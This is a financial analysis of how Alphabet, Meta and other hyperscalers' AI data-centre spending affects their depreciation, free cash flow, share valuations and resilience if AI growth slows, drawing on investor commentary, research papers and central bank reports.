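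Alphabet's depreciation is about $33 billion a year. If it spends $300 billion in 2027 and machines are depreciated over six years, its 2026 and 2027 purchases would together account for $60 billion of depreciation a year. The current figure already includes some of the 2026 machines, and old ones will drop out of it, but most of the increase is still to come.

Profit can fall before then for other reasons. Meta's operating profit fell 8% in the second quarter of 2026, even though revenue rose 28%. Costs rose by $15 billion, of which depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for things like patents) accounted for only $2 billion. Legal charges and redundancy pay added $3.6 billion. The large depreciation charges from the 2026 data centres had not yet begun.

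### How long a server lasts

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the crash of 2008, thinks the companies assume their servers will last too long. In November 2025 he wrote on X that stretching the life of assets to raise profits was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that because Nvidia brings out new chips every year or two, companies buying huge numbers of them should not have been lengthening the assumed lives of their servers. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

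The companies had been lengthening the useful lives they assume for their equipment. Microsoft extended them from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023, which reduced its depreciation that year by $3.9 billion. Oracle went from five years to six. Meta went from five to five and a half at the start of 2025 and expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion.

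Amazon raised its estimate of how long its equipment would last from five years to six in 2024, but in January 2025 it cut the estimate for some servers and networking equipment back to five, because AI was developing so quickly. That same month, Meta added six months to its own estimate. The two companies own different mixes of equipment, but both were buying large numbers of Nvidia's chips, and it is hard to believe that either knew to within six months how long its equipment would last.

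Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to analysts that customers assume a life of four to six years for its chips because they stay useful that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still busy. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said at about the same time that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were in full use. Both companies have an interest in the answer, but their examples count against a physical life of two or three years.

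Burry responded that a chip can be in use without being worth much, which is the stronger part of his case. Suppose a server costs $100 and brings in $40 after running costs in its first year, then $25, $15, $10, $6 and $4. Over six years it earns back exactly what it cost. After three years it has brought in $80 and has $20 still to come, but a company that spreads the cost evenly over six years has charged only $50 against profit and still values the server at $50 on its books.

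Servers could last six years, as Nvidia says, and their owner could still have reported too much profit in the first three, as Burry says. The owner would eventually have to correct its accounts, either with a sudden write-down or through several years in which depreciation exceeds what the old servers bring in.

Which pattern fits depends mostly on rents for old chips. Rents for Nvidia's H100 had fallen steeply by late 2024, but in 2026 computing power is scarce and even old machines are being rented out, so depreciating them over six years looks reasonable. The shortage may not last that long, though. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has acknowledged the risk, saying he didn't want to get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips.

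Calling this fraud goes too far. The companies publish the server lives they use and how much each change adds to profit, so an investor who prefers three years can redo the calculation. But the amounts have grown since Burry wrote. If the five companies spend $750 billion in 2026, 60% of that on servers, a three-year life would add $75 billion a year to depreciation on that year's purchases alone.

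None of this affects free cash flow, which counts the whole $100 when the company pays for the server. But how long servers actually last does affect it. A company that spends $120 billion a year on servers will eventually have $720 billion worth of working machines if they last six years, and only $360 billion worth if they last three. With three-year servers, it would have to spend twice as much each year to run the same services.

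### A lasting cost, a dip or a widening gap

If the spending is mainly a hedge, it is likely to become a permanent cost of staying in business. Capex would eventually stop growing but stay high, because Alphabet and Meta would have to keep replacing servers to defend their existing revenue. Free cash flow would recover a little, then stay well below its old level. Profit margins would keep shrinking for several years after capex levelled off, as in the table of depreciation charges.

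If the companies are mainly filling orders, the deficits should be temporary. The companies pay for the servers first, customers pay over the following years, and operating cash flow eventually overtakes capex. Alphabet's figures make this believable. Excluding changes in working capital, it generated $59.7 billion of cash from operations in the third quarter, 34% more than a year earlier. If that growth continued, Alphabet would generate about $310 billion in 2027, just enough to cover capex of $300 billion.

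That projection is optimistic. It is based on a single quarter, and lower tax payments probably raised that quarter's cash flow. Operating cash flow including working capital grew by only 13% in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate it would reach about $210 billion in 2027, and Alphabet would need another $90 billion from its reserves, lenders or shareholders.

A full bet on AI would look more like the second calculation, repeated each year. Capex would keep growing faster than operating cash flow, and the deficit would widen each year, because the companies would be building for revenue that nobody had yet promised. The deficit would close only when that revenue arrived or investors stopped funding the deficit. Meta's forecasts that it will need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside funding fit this pattern best.

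For Alphabet, the most useful figure to watch over the next two years is operating cash flow before changes in working capital, compared with capex. If the company is building to fill orders, that cash flow should keep growing by about a third a year, and the $567.7 billion backlog should turn into revenue on schedule. Cash flow growth of only 10% to 15% while capex keeps climbing would suggest the spending is a bet.

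For Meta, non-advertising revenue matters more. It was about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $443 million from Reality Labs. If it is still only a few billion dollars a quarter in late 2028 and capex has levelled off, the spending will have been an expensive way to defend Meta's advertising business. If capex is still rising by then and Meta is borrowing to pay for it, the company will have a larger bet on AI than it does now.

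A recovery in free cash flow would support the orders view only if it came from higher operating cash flow while the companies were still buying servers and had not shifted the cost into leases. Alphabet could produce a recovery within a year by cutting its server orders, but that would be poor evidence that its earlier servers had paid off. Meta could produce one by moving more construction into ventures like Hyperion, but its commitments under leases that have not yet started would then grow as capex fell. A shorter accounting life for servers, or a large write-down of old ones, would be a warning even if free cash flow improved that year.

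## What each view implies for what the shares are worth

A share is worth the cash the company can eventually pay its owner. Some capex only maintains current profits, so it reduces that cash every year for as long as the company exists. The rest should increase it later. Two investors can agree on every figure in a company's accounts and still disagree by trillions of dollars about its value if they disagree about how much of its capex is of each kind.

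### One third of the capex, or all of it

Suppose a company has operating cash flow of $170 billion a year and capex of $200 billion, which is close to Alphabet's position. If a third of the capex is maintenance, the company could stop expanding and pay its owners about $103 billion a year, which makes it worth about $2.6 trillion at a multiple of 25. If all the capex is maintenance, the owners' yearly cash is minus $30 billion, and the valuation is negative at any multiple.

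| Share of capex that is maintenance | Owners' yearly cash | Value at 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | $170bn | $4.3tn |
| One third | $103bn | $2.6tn |
| One half | $70bn | $1.8tn |
| Two thirds | $37bn | $0.9tn |
| All | –$30bn | none |

A multiple of 25 suits an investor who wants a return of 8% a year and expects the cash to grow by 4% a year for ever. If the cash never grew, the same investor should pay 12.5 times, or $1.3 trillion for the company where one third of capex is maintenance. So the value at 25 times already assumes that some of the growth capex will work.

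Wasting a year's growth capex would hurt shareholders far less than finding out that the same spending was maintenance. If the company wasted $133 billion on growth in one year and then stopped, shareholders would lose $133 billion once. If that spending turned out to be maintenance, the company would have to repeat it every year, which would take $3.3 trillion off its value at a multiple of 25.

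Alphabet was worth about $3.3 trillion after its shares fell in October 2026. If investors value the company at 25 times the yearly cash it generates for its owners, that price implies about $133 billion of such cash. Its operating cash flow was $179.5 billion in the year to September, so these investors would be treating only about $47 billion of its capex as maintenance, or roughly a quarter of the 2026 plan. If they treated half the plan as maintenance, the same multiple would value the company at $2 trillion.

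Warren Buffett, the investor who built Berkshire Hathaway, called this kind of yearly cash "owner earnings" in his 1986 letter to shareholders. To calculate it, he subtracted whatever a business has to spend to keep its sales volume and competitive position. By that definition, servers that Google buys to stop people leaving Search for ChatGPT count as maintenance, even if they don't replace older ones.

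### Why a successful defence can lower the share's value

Suppose that before AI assistants appeared, the same company needed only $30 billion of capex a year to hold its position. That left $140 billion a year in cash for its owners, and at 25 times that amount the company was worth $3.5 trillion. Now it has to spend another $50 billion a year to stop people switching to a rival's assistant. Even if no customers leave, the owners' yearly cash falls to $90 billion and the company's value to about $2.3 trillion.

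Without the defensive spending, the company would lose half its operating cash flow and be worth about $1.4 trillion. The spending is therefore the right decision, and it makes ruin much less likely. But shareholders are still $1.25 trillion worse off than before the threat appeared, because the company has to spend the money every year and it adds no income. If the defence cost more than $85 billion a year, shareholders would do better to let the business shrink.

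Investors might pay a higher multiple for a safer company, but the multiple would have to rise from 25 to 39 to restore the old value. They can spread their risk by owning other companies, so they are unlikely to pay that much more for safety.

The hedge view is hard to offer shareholders as reassurance, because if the data centres are there to protect Search, the spending on them should count as maintenance. Critics who call the spending a reckless bet are treating it as growth capex, which a company can stop if it fails. Wang and Chen make the related point that cloud companies may lose customers and partners if they don't invest, but can still destroy value by building capacity that only preserves their position.

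The same server can also move from one category to the other. If a better model raises Meta's advertising revenue, the servers that run it are growth capex. Once competitors have equally good models, Meta may need those servers just to maintain that revenue.

### What the revenue has to cover

If the spending is meant to bring in new income, either from signed orders or from a bet on future demand, it should pass a test that Wang and Chen set out as a payback condition:

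*yearly AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + required return × invested capital*

Yearly depreciation is capex divided by useful life. For example, $200 billion of assets might bring depreciation of $24 billion a year if the servers last six years, plus $16 billion a year in electricity, staff and repairs. If investors want a 10% return, or $20 billion, AI revenue has to reach $60 billion a year to cover all three.

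The answer depends heavily on how long the servers last. With a three-year life, depreciation is $44 billion and the company needs $80 billion. If it can sell only three quarters of its capacity, it has to charge about a third more for what it sells.

The revenue needed for a 10% return also falls as the servers age, but rents for the chips could easily fall much further by the fourth year. At that point, the assets are worth $128 billion on the company's books, so a 10% return is only $12.8 billion and the required revenue has dropped to about $53 billion.

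At the same ratio, the $500 billion of assets that Alphabet may buy in 2026 and 2027 would require about $150 billion of revenue a year. That is more than Google Cloud's current revenue, though Search and YouTube could supply part of the $150 billion.

A company with a signed order for $60 billion a year passes the test until the contract ends, and no one has to forecast demand to know that. A bet can pass only on average. If revenue will be either $180 billion a year or nothing, a one in three chance of success gives expected revenue of $60 billion, which is just enough, but the company still fails the test two times out of three.

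Interest rates affect both kinds of spending. The yield on ten-year American government bonds passed 5.30% in October 2026, its highest level since 2002, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Investors who can earn that much from the government want a higher return from a data centre. An extra percentage point of required return adds only $2 billion to the $60 billion hurdle, but it has a much larger effect on the share price. An investor who wants 9% instead of 8%, and still expects growth of 4%, should pay 20 times yearly cash instead of 25, which lowers the value of the $2.6 trillion company to $2.1 trillion.

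Better use of the chips could lower the hurdle. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, four Microsoft researchers (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of sending users' long and short requests to separate groups of chips. In one peak hour of real traffic, this roughly halved the number of chips needed. Short requests no longer had to wait behind long ones, so each chip could handle many more at a time.

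That is a large saving, but the same researchers expect the price of AI at any given level of ability to keep falling. Costs must fall just as quickly to maintain returns. If every cloud company learns to sort requests, competition may force them to pass most of the saving on to customers.

### Counting revenue that didn't leave

The payback condition doesn't distinguish revenue that AI added from revenue that would otherwise have disappeared. Suppose a company earns $250 billion a year from advertising, builds $200 billion of data centres and still earns $250 billion a year afterwards. If advertising revenue would have fallen to $190 billion without the data centres, they preserved $60 billion a year, exactly the amount needed to meet the condition. If it would have stayed at $250 billion anyway, they contributed no revenue.

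Revenue the company keeps should count as much as new revenue, after subtracting the other costs of earning it. If 30 cents of every advertising dollar goes on costs the company would avoid if it lost the revenue, such as sales staff and payments to partners, the data centres have to protect about $86 billion of revenue to contribute $60 billion.

Nobody can directly observe the effect of this spending, because we can't see how the same company would have done without it. Google can withhold one AI feature from a random group of users, but that test won't show what would have happened if Google had stopped investing for five years while its rivals carried on. Even new AI revenue is hard to measure because, as Wang and Chen note, companies often report it together with other cloud or software sales.

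The estimate therefore depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the spending. An executive can justify almost any data centre by assuming a large enough loss without it, and a critic can reject the same project by assuming no loss. Companies could partly address this by publishing the loss they expect to avoid before they spend the money. Investors could then at least see whether the estimate rose as spending increased.

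### Whether the boom is a bubble

Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* is mainly about whether investors are paying too much for AI. They define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash can't justify, and propose five kinds of evidence for finding one:

- how much of a company's business really depends on AI
- what its expected cash is worth under several scenarios
- whether its share price is growing explosively
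- how much excitement surrounds it, and how many new shares companies are selling
- whether its capex can pay for itself

Researchers test for explosive growth by checking whether the level of a share's price predicts its next change. For an ordinary share, it mostly doesn't. In an explosive period, a higher price tends to be followed by a bigger rise, and repeating the test over many periods can show when this pattern began. But explosive profit growth may justify such a price, so the test can't identify a bubble by itself.

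Wang and Chen reviewed existing research and designed a study for later, but didn't run these tests themselves. In May 2026 they concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They were most worried about the private valuations of AI labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They thought the valuations of the largest listed infrastructure companies were better supported, because those companies already had substantial revenue.

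Many of the hyperscalers' orders depend on AI labs' ability to keep raising money. Wang and Chen recognise this danger and suggest testing whether AI companies' revenue depends on one another's continued spending.

Explosive share prices also aren't the hyperscalers' obvious problem at the moment. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reports that an index of the Magnificent Seven had fallen 3.7% in 2026 by late July. Shareholders can lose money if the companies build too many data centres, even if they never paid a bubble price for the shares.

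### Three falls

Meta's and Alphabet's shares have dropped sharply several times after the companies reported results and discussed higher spending. The table compares three recent falls.

| | Meta, 30 October 2025 | Alphabet, 23 July 2026 | Alphabet, 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the shares | 11% | more than 7% | 12.6% at the close, up to 13% during the day |
| Revenue (forecast) | $51.2bn ($49.5bn) | $119.8bn ($116.9bn) | $127.6bn ($128.0bn) |
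| Profit per share (forecast) | $1.05 ($6.72) | $2.85, adjusted ($2.89) | $2.12 (about $3.01) |
| Spending news | "notably larger" capex in 2026 | 2026 plan raised by $15bn | quarterly capex above $51bn, significant increase in 2027 |

Meta's spending is a more likely cause of its one-day fall, the steepest since October 2022, than the $16 billion tax charge that Newser's *Meta Stock Plunges After Tax Hit Hammers Earnings* (2025) emphasized most. The charge used no cash, and without it Meta would have earned $7.25 a share, more than analysts expected, according to Sherwood News' *Meta posts record revenue but misses on earnings*. Revenue also beat the forecast. Besides warning about 2026, Meta had raised the bottom of its range for 2025 capex from $66 billion to $70 billion, according to Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025).

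The best evidence that spending itself moved a share price comes from the evening of 22 July 2026, when Alphabet published its results before announcing a higher capex plan. Its shares were volatile but mostly flat after the results. They dipped when Anat Ashkenazi announced the plan on the call, and were soon down about 3%, according to Sophia and Cai in *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat*.

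The rest of the fall came later and is harder to explain. Alphabet had also reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, and had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) points out that the company had bought back no shares for a second quarter and still had a $40 billion share offering to come. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) found no single clear reason and offered only guesses.

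However, the size of the July fall is consistent with investors treating the increase in capex as maintenance, though this may be a coincidence. Analysts had expected capex of $187.1 billion in 2026, and the middle of Alphabet's new range was about $13 billion higher. If Alphabet was worth about $3.8 trillion, as it was before its October results, a 7% fall removed around $270 billion, or about 20 times the extra capex. Investors would have marked the shares down by about that much if they thought Alphabet would have to spend the extra $13 billion every year without earning anything more from it.

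The fall in Alphabet's shares is hard to reconcile with the view that the company is simply filling orders. Ashkenazi said that demand still exceeded capacity, and that part of the increase in capex came from suppliers delivering faster than expected. Google Cloud had just grown by 82%, while analysts had expected 64%. If investors had believed that more capex meant more profitable orders, the shares should have risen. The fall fits both the hedge view, in which the cost keeps recurring, and the bet view, in which the money may be lost, so it doesn't show which of those two is right.

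October's fall is much harder to interpret because nearly all the news came out at once. Revenue was only 0.3% below the forecast, but losses on shares in other companies took 55 cents off profit per share (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Profit would have been well short of the forecast even without those losses. The same earnings report also showed slower growth in Search. A general sell-off doesn't explain the drop, since four out of five shares in the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose that day and bond yields fell.

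Alphabet had already told investors in July to expect a significant increase in capex in 2027. The weakness in Search was new, and the fall was nearly twice as large. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told Huamani that investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating". A weaker core business and the higher cost of protecting it may together have worried them more than either would have alone.

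A one-day fall in a share price shows how much investors' expectations changed, but it can't show whether the spending is wise. For years, investors rewarded higher AI spending as long as revenue was rising, Wittenstein and Vlastelica write. By July 2026, Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners was telling Wittenstein and Vlastelica that "now it is the less the better". The companies' cash flow had deteriorated in the meantime, so both reactions could have been reasonable, though investors may also have been wrong in either period.

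### What investors pay now

Most published multiples compare a share's price with the company's profit, usually the profit analysts forecast for the next year. Microsoft traded at 19 times profit in late July 2026, below its average of 27 over the previous ten years. Meta traded at about 14 times, below its average of 20. Alphabet traded at 21.3 times on 23 July, according to The Motley Fool's *Alphabet Just Posted a Monster Quarter. The Stock Dropped Anyway* (2026).

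Investors used to pay much more, relative to profit, for the largest technology companies than for others. By August, the ten biggest companies in the S&P 500, nine of them in technology, traded at 19.8 times forecast profit and the other 490 at 19.3, according to JPMorgan figures cited in *Big tech is getting bigger, but its valuations are shrinking* (O'Mahony, 2026). Profits at the big technology companies had grown faster than their share prices.

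After the October fall, Alphabet's multiple was at its lowest since 2012, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Fast 500 Milliarden US-Dollar weg* (2026). But any multiple that includes Alphabet's 2026 profit may be misleading, because unrealised gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic made up 69% of second-quarter profit, by Fortune's (2026) calculation.

Bank of America valued Google's core search business at about 10 times earnings, compared with 18.7 for the S&P 500 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*). If investors want an 8% return and the business pays out all its profit, a multiple of 10 implies that they expect profit to shrink by 2% a year for ever. A multiple of 18.7 implies that they expect it to grow by nearly 3% a year. Search revenue was still growing by 12% in the latest quarter, so either the business was very cheap or investors expected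 growth to fall sharply. They may also have been subtracting the capital spending that protects Search from their valuation of it.

Profit multiples make companies that are building heavily look cheaper than they are, because much of the cost of their new servers hasn't yet been deducted from profit. Alphabet's operating income is about $163 billion a year at its mid-2026 rate. If depreciation rose by $40 billion and nothing else changed, profit would fall by about a quarter, and a share that had traded at 20 times profit would trade at about 26 times profit at the same price.

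Brad Warden, a portfolio manager at Nomura Asset Management who holds Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that the companies look cheap but are "guilty until proven innocent". He still expects the spending to earn a return. The CNBC Investing Club kept its Alphabet shares in October because of Google Cloud's growth, but cut its target price from $400 to $350 and said it might buy more at 17 to 18 times earnings, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Investing Club Cuts Alphabet Rating While Holding Its Position* (2026).

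Analysts disagree about how much Alphabet will spend. After the July results, Michael Morris of Guggenheim Securities expected capex of nearly $350 billion in 2027, compared with an average forecast of $265 billion, according to Webull's *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*. At a multiple of 25, that $85 billion difference would reduce Alphabet's value by more than $2 trillion if it were all maintenance capex that recurred every year, but it wouldn't change the value if it were a single year's growth capex that earned exactly the return investors require.

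Laura Martin of Needham thought the shares could stay under pressure despite good results, and that Alphabet couldn't keep its investors or its staff unless the price rose. A low price also makes the data centres more expensive to fund. After a 12.6% fall, Alphabet has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of any future earnings from the data centres.

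## What would happen if AI growth slowed

In November 2025 the BBC asked Sundar Pichai how Alphabet would cope if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. He said no company would be immune, "including us". The damage would depend on why growth slowed. Customers might buy less than expected, compute might become so cheap that recent servers never earn back their price, a large AI lab might be unable to pay, or governments and labs might hold development back. Each kind of slowdown would hurt different companies, and some could even gain if governments and labs held development back.

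### Customers buy less than expected

AI companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, a scenario study (Matsuoka, July 2026), calculates how fast token use has to grow to fill the data centres that companies have announced.

Under those plans, capacity grows to about 2.6 times its 2026 level by 2029. Better software also cuts the data that chips have to move for each token by about 30% a year. If the number of tokens doubles every year, the chips' work grows by 40% a year and reaches 2.7 times its 2026 level by 2029, which is just enough to fill the data centres. If the number of tokens grows by only 50% a year, the work grows by 5% a year, and more than half the capacity is idle in 2029.

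Recent growth has been much faster than that. By May 2026, Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier. But Matsuoka thinks such figures overstate demand, because they include AI summaries that Google adds to searches without users asking for them and AI agents that read the same text repeatedly. Matsuoka estimates that underlying demand doubles or triples each year, which is enough, but not by a wide margin. Some businesses had also begun to ration their staff's use of AI after spending a year's budget in a few months.

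In a slowdown, a cloud company would first see customers signing fewer new contracts. Its revenue might hold up for another year or two because of the contracts already signed.

### Compute becomes cheap

Demand could also keep growing while prices collapse. Matsuoka estimates that moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data through a newly bought AI chip in 2026 costs about 17 cents, including a share of the chip's purchase price. An old, paid-off chip does the same work for about 5 cents. At a price of 10 cents, the owner of the old chip makes a profit, but the new buyer never recovers the purchase price.

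Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have some protection because they own many older chips. Oracle has done most of its building recently and probably has much less protection. Companies that use compute themselves would also benefit from lower prices. Google could answer searches more cheaply, and Meta could run larger advertising models. These companies would still have overpaid for the servers they already owned.

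The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) considers what would happen to ten hyperscalers (a wider group than the five here) if their equipment lasted three years instead of the seven that their accounts imply. Their combined operating margin would fall by more than 9 percentage points. If they borrowed to replace the equipment, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion.

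### A large AI lab cannot pay

This slowdown could arrive within a single quarter. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an IMF article by Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), describes a review of 14 circular deals since 2023. The deals combined about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, or almost $1.50 for every dollar of finance. If a company that received the money got into trouble, its backers would be hurt as both suppliers and shareholders, and the loans behind the deals would become riskier.

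Matsuoka traces how a shortfall at OpenAI could spread. OpenAI would cut its payments to Oracle, Oracle would struggle to service the debt it had taken on to build for OpenAI, and both would order less from Nvidia. OpenAI's reported commitments of about $1.15 trillion include looser agreements as well as signed contracts, so some could be cancelled without anyone breaking a contract.

The harm also depends on why the lab failed. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more compute, and Oracle could probably find a new tenant, though perhaps at a lower rent. If customers lost interest in AI altogether, Oracle would have no tenant to replace OpenAI.

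### Governments or labs slow development

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Neither proposal would lead labs to switch off many servers immediately. A lab that had to pause could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, although a lasting limit would reduce the need for the largest training clusters.

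Limits on construction could have a larger effect. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

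Limits on new data centres might benefit a company that had already finished building, because capacity would become scarcer, but they would hurt one with servers on order and nowhere to put them. An agreement that bound every company could even make the hyperscalers more valuable, because each could spend less without the risk of falling behind the others, though they would still have to honour existing contracts.

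### Which years' data centres are most exposed

Matsuoka concludes that capacity bought in 2027 is safer than capacity bought in 2026 or 2028–29. He calculates what share of each year's tokens must sell at the high prices charged for the best models for the chips to break even, and assumes that 10–20% is realistic.

If the price of the best models holds up, purchases made in 2028–29 need a share of 10–17%, which is achievable, while those made in 2026 need 31%. If cheap models push down the price of the best ones and memory chips stay scarce, purchases made in 2028–29 need 21–38%. Purchases made in 2027 need only 8–11% in every case.

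Buyers in 2026 paid record prices for memory, which makes up 40–50% of an AI chip's material cost. The Nvidia chips due in 2027 move data twice as fast and cost about 30% more. Buyers in 2028 and 2029 will have to compete with the owners of those 2027 chips and of older chips that are already paid off.

The results depend on several assumptions:

- Owners spread the cost of chips over four years.
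- Memory prices either return to normal from 2028 or stay high until 2030.
- Electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.
- The best models' prices either stay fixed or remain at seven times the price of cheap ones.
- Companies build what they have announced, whatever happens to demand.

Matsuoka gives a crash a 25% chance. That figure is a personal judgement, which began at 15% and rose to 30% before settling there.

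The study fits Oracle and the specialist AI clouds better than Alphabet or Meta. It assumes that owners buy chips from Nvidia and recoup their spending by selling tokens, whereas Alphabet designs its own chips and Meta uses many of its servers to rank advertisements. Still, the years exposed to a slowdown matter for all of them, because companies are making final decisions on 2028–29 data centres now, during a shortage. On these figures, Meta's decision to leave its 2028 server orders open looks sensible.

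### A stress test for Alphabet

Suppose AI growth slows sharply at the start of 2027. Alphabet's recent quarterly figures imply yearly operating income of about $163 billion after $33 billion of depreciation, $328 billion of advertising revenue and $123 billion of cloud revenue. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the year to September 2026. The test adds these assumptions:

- **Capex.** Alphabet would otherwise have spent $300 billion a year. It cuts this to $150 billion, a little above the average of its June purchase commitments for later years. In the first year it gets down only to $200 billion, because servers already on order keep arriving.
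- **Depreciation.** Servers are 60% of purchases and last six years, and everything else lasts twenty. Each $100 billion of purchases therefore adds $12 billion a year, half of it in the year of purchase. Another $100 billion of equipment from 2026 enters service at the start of the test, and old equipment drops out at a rate of $3 billion a year.
- **Cloud.** Growth falls from 103% to 10% a year, and each extra dollar of revenue adds 50 cents of profit before depreciation. Revenue over the first two years comes to $284 billion, slightly more than the $260 billion of signed orders that Alphabet expected in June to turn into revenue within 24 months.
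- **Advertising.** Revenue either stays level or falls by 10% in the first year and doesn't recover. Each lost dollar costs 70 cents of profit.
- **Everything else.** Tax payments, working capital and other costs don't change. Level advertising revenue is pessimistic for a growing business, which makes some allowance for rising wages and electricity bills.

In the first year, Cloud adds $6 billion to operating income before depreciation, raising it from $196 billion to $202 billion. Depreciation rises from $33 billion to $54 billion, because the late 2026 equipment and the new purchases each add $12 billion, while depreciation on old machines falls by $3 billion. Operating income is therefore $148 billion. Operating cash flow is $186 billion, and after $200 billion of capex, free cash flow is minus $14 billion.

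| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $200bn | $150bn | $150bn |
| Depreciation | $54bn | $72bn | $87bn |
| Operating income, advertising level | $148bn | $137bn | $129bn |
| Free cash flow, advertising level | –$14bn | $43bn | $50bn |
| Operating income, advertising down 10% | $125bn | $114bn | $106bn |
| Free cash flow, advertising down 10% | –$37bn | $20bn | $27bn |

Free cash flow recovers in the second year because Alphabet is buying fewer servers, but profit keeps falling as depreciation on earlier purchases builds up. By the third year operating income is 21% below its starting level if advertising holds and 35% below if it doesn't, though Alphabet remains very profitable in both cases.

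Most of the difference in outcome comes from cutting capex. If Alphabet kept spending $300 billion a year through the slump, it would run a total deficit of about $321 billion over the three years, even if advertising revenue held steady. The size of the loss depends at least as much on how soon managers admit that growth has slowed as on the slowdown itself.

If compute also became cheap and new servers lasted only three years, depreciation in the third year would be about $53 billion higher. That is 9.5% of Alphabet's revenue in the test, close to the fall in margins the IMF calculated. Operating income would drop to $76 billion if advertising stayed level, or to $53 billion if it fell 10%. Free cash flow wouldn't change at first, but Alphabet would have to replace the servers sooner.

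The table leaves out two other possible costs. If tenants' failures forced Alphabet to pay a quarter of its $98.5 billion of guarantees, and the leases it had signed but not yet started added $9 billion a year, a 10% fall in advertising would leave a three-year deficit of about $42 billion instead of a $10 billion surplus. Alphabet raised almost that much from bonds and new shares in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though raising money would cost more in a slump.

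### Whether the core business would stay safe

According to the hedge view, if AI disappoints, the core business will still be able to cover the cost of the AI spending. The stress test supports this as long as advertising falls by no more than about 10%. Whether a 10% fall is a severe enough test depends on what else goes wrong at the same time.

Google has withstood an advertising downturn before. Its revenue grew by almost 9% in 2009, while American advertising spending fell by more than a tenth. Advertisers kept paying for search because they could see which clicks led to sales.

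After the dot-com boom, Yahoo's revenue fell 35%, from $1.1 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001, partly because many of its advertisers were internet start-ups that had run out of money. Google and Meta have a much wider range of advertisers today. Some are AI companies, but neither Google nor Meta publishes how much of its revenue comes from them.

A slump in AI could hurt ordinary advertisers by weakening the wider economy. If the five hyperscalers halved their combined spending of about $750 billion, builders and equipment makers would lose about $375 billion of orders a year, equal to roughly 1% of American output, although much of the equipment comes from abroad. People who own technology shares would feel poorer and might spend less, and shops would then cut their advertising budgets.

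Share prices and credit have already moved together. On 5 November 2026, when investors feared that the midterm results would slow data-centre construction, Reuters reported that the Nasdaq 100 index was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion in market value. Shares in the heavily indebted CoreWeave fell 12%, and the price of insurance against its default rose to a record. Later that month, companies in the broader Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in a week, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), but share prices then partly recovered. Advertising showed no sign of falling too, though a few weeks is too short to tell.

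Official concern grew during 2026. In April, the IMF treated the early ageing of hyperscalers' equipment mainly as a problem for the companies themselves. By October, Vamvakidis and Wu listed a fall in AI-related share prices as one of the three main risks to global finance. They also warned that governments now have less room to support the economy after a shock, because public debt is high and inflation is rising again.

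The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to spread trouble from one market to another. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion.

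EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. A company that has promised to buy electricity will at least receive the electricity, so any likely loss is much smaller than the total.

The European Central Bank (ECB) is less worried about banks than about the investors who deal with them. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with funds and other non-bank lenders. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB also thinks cheaper AI models could undermine the earnings investors expect.

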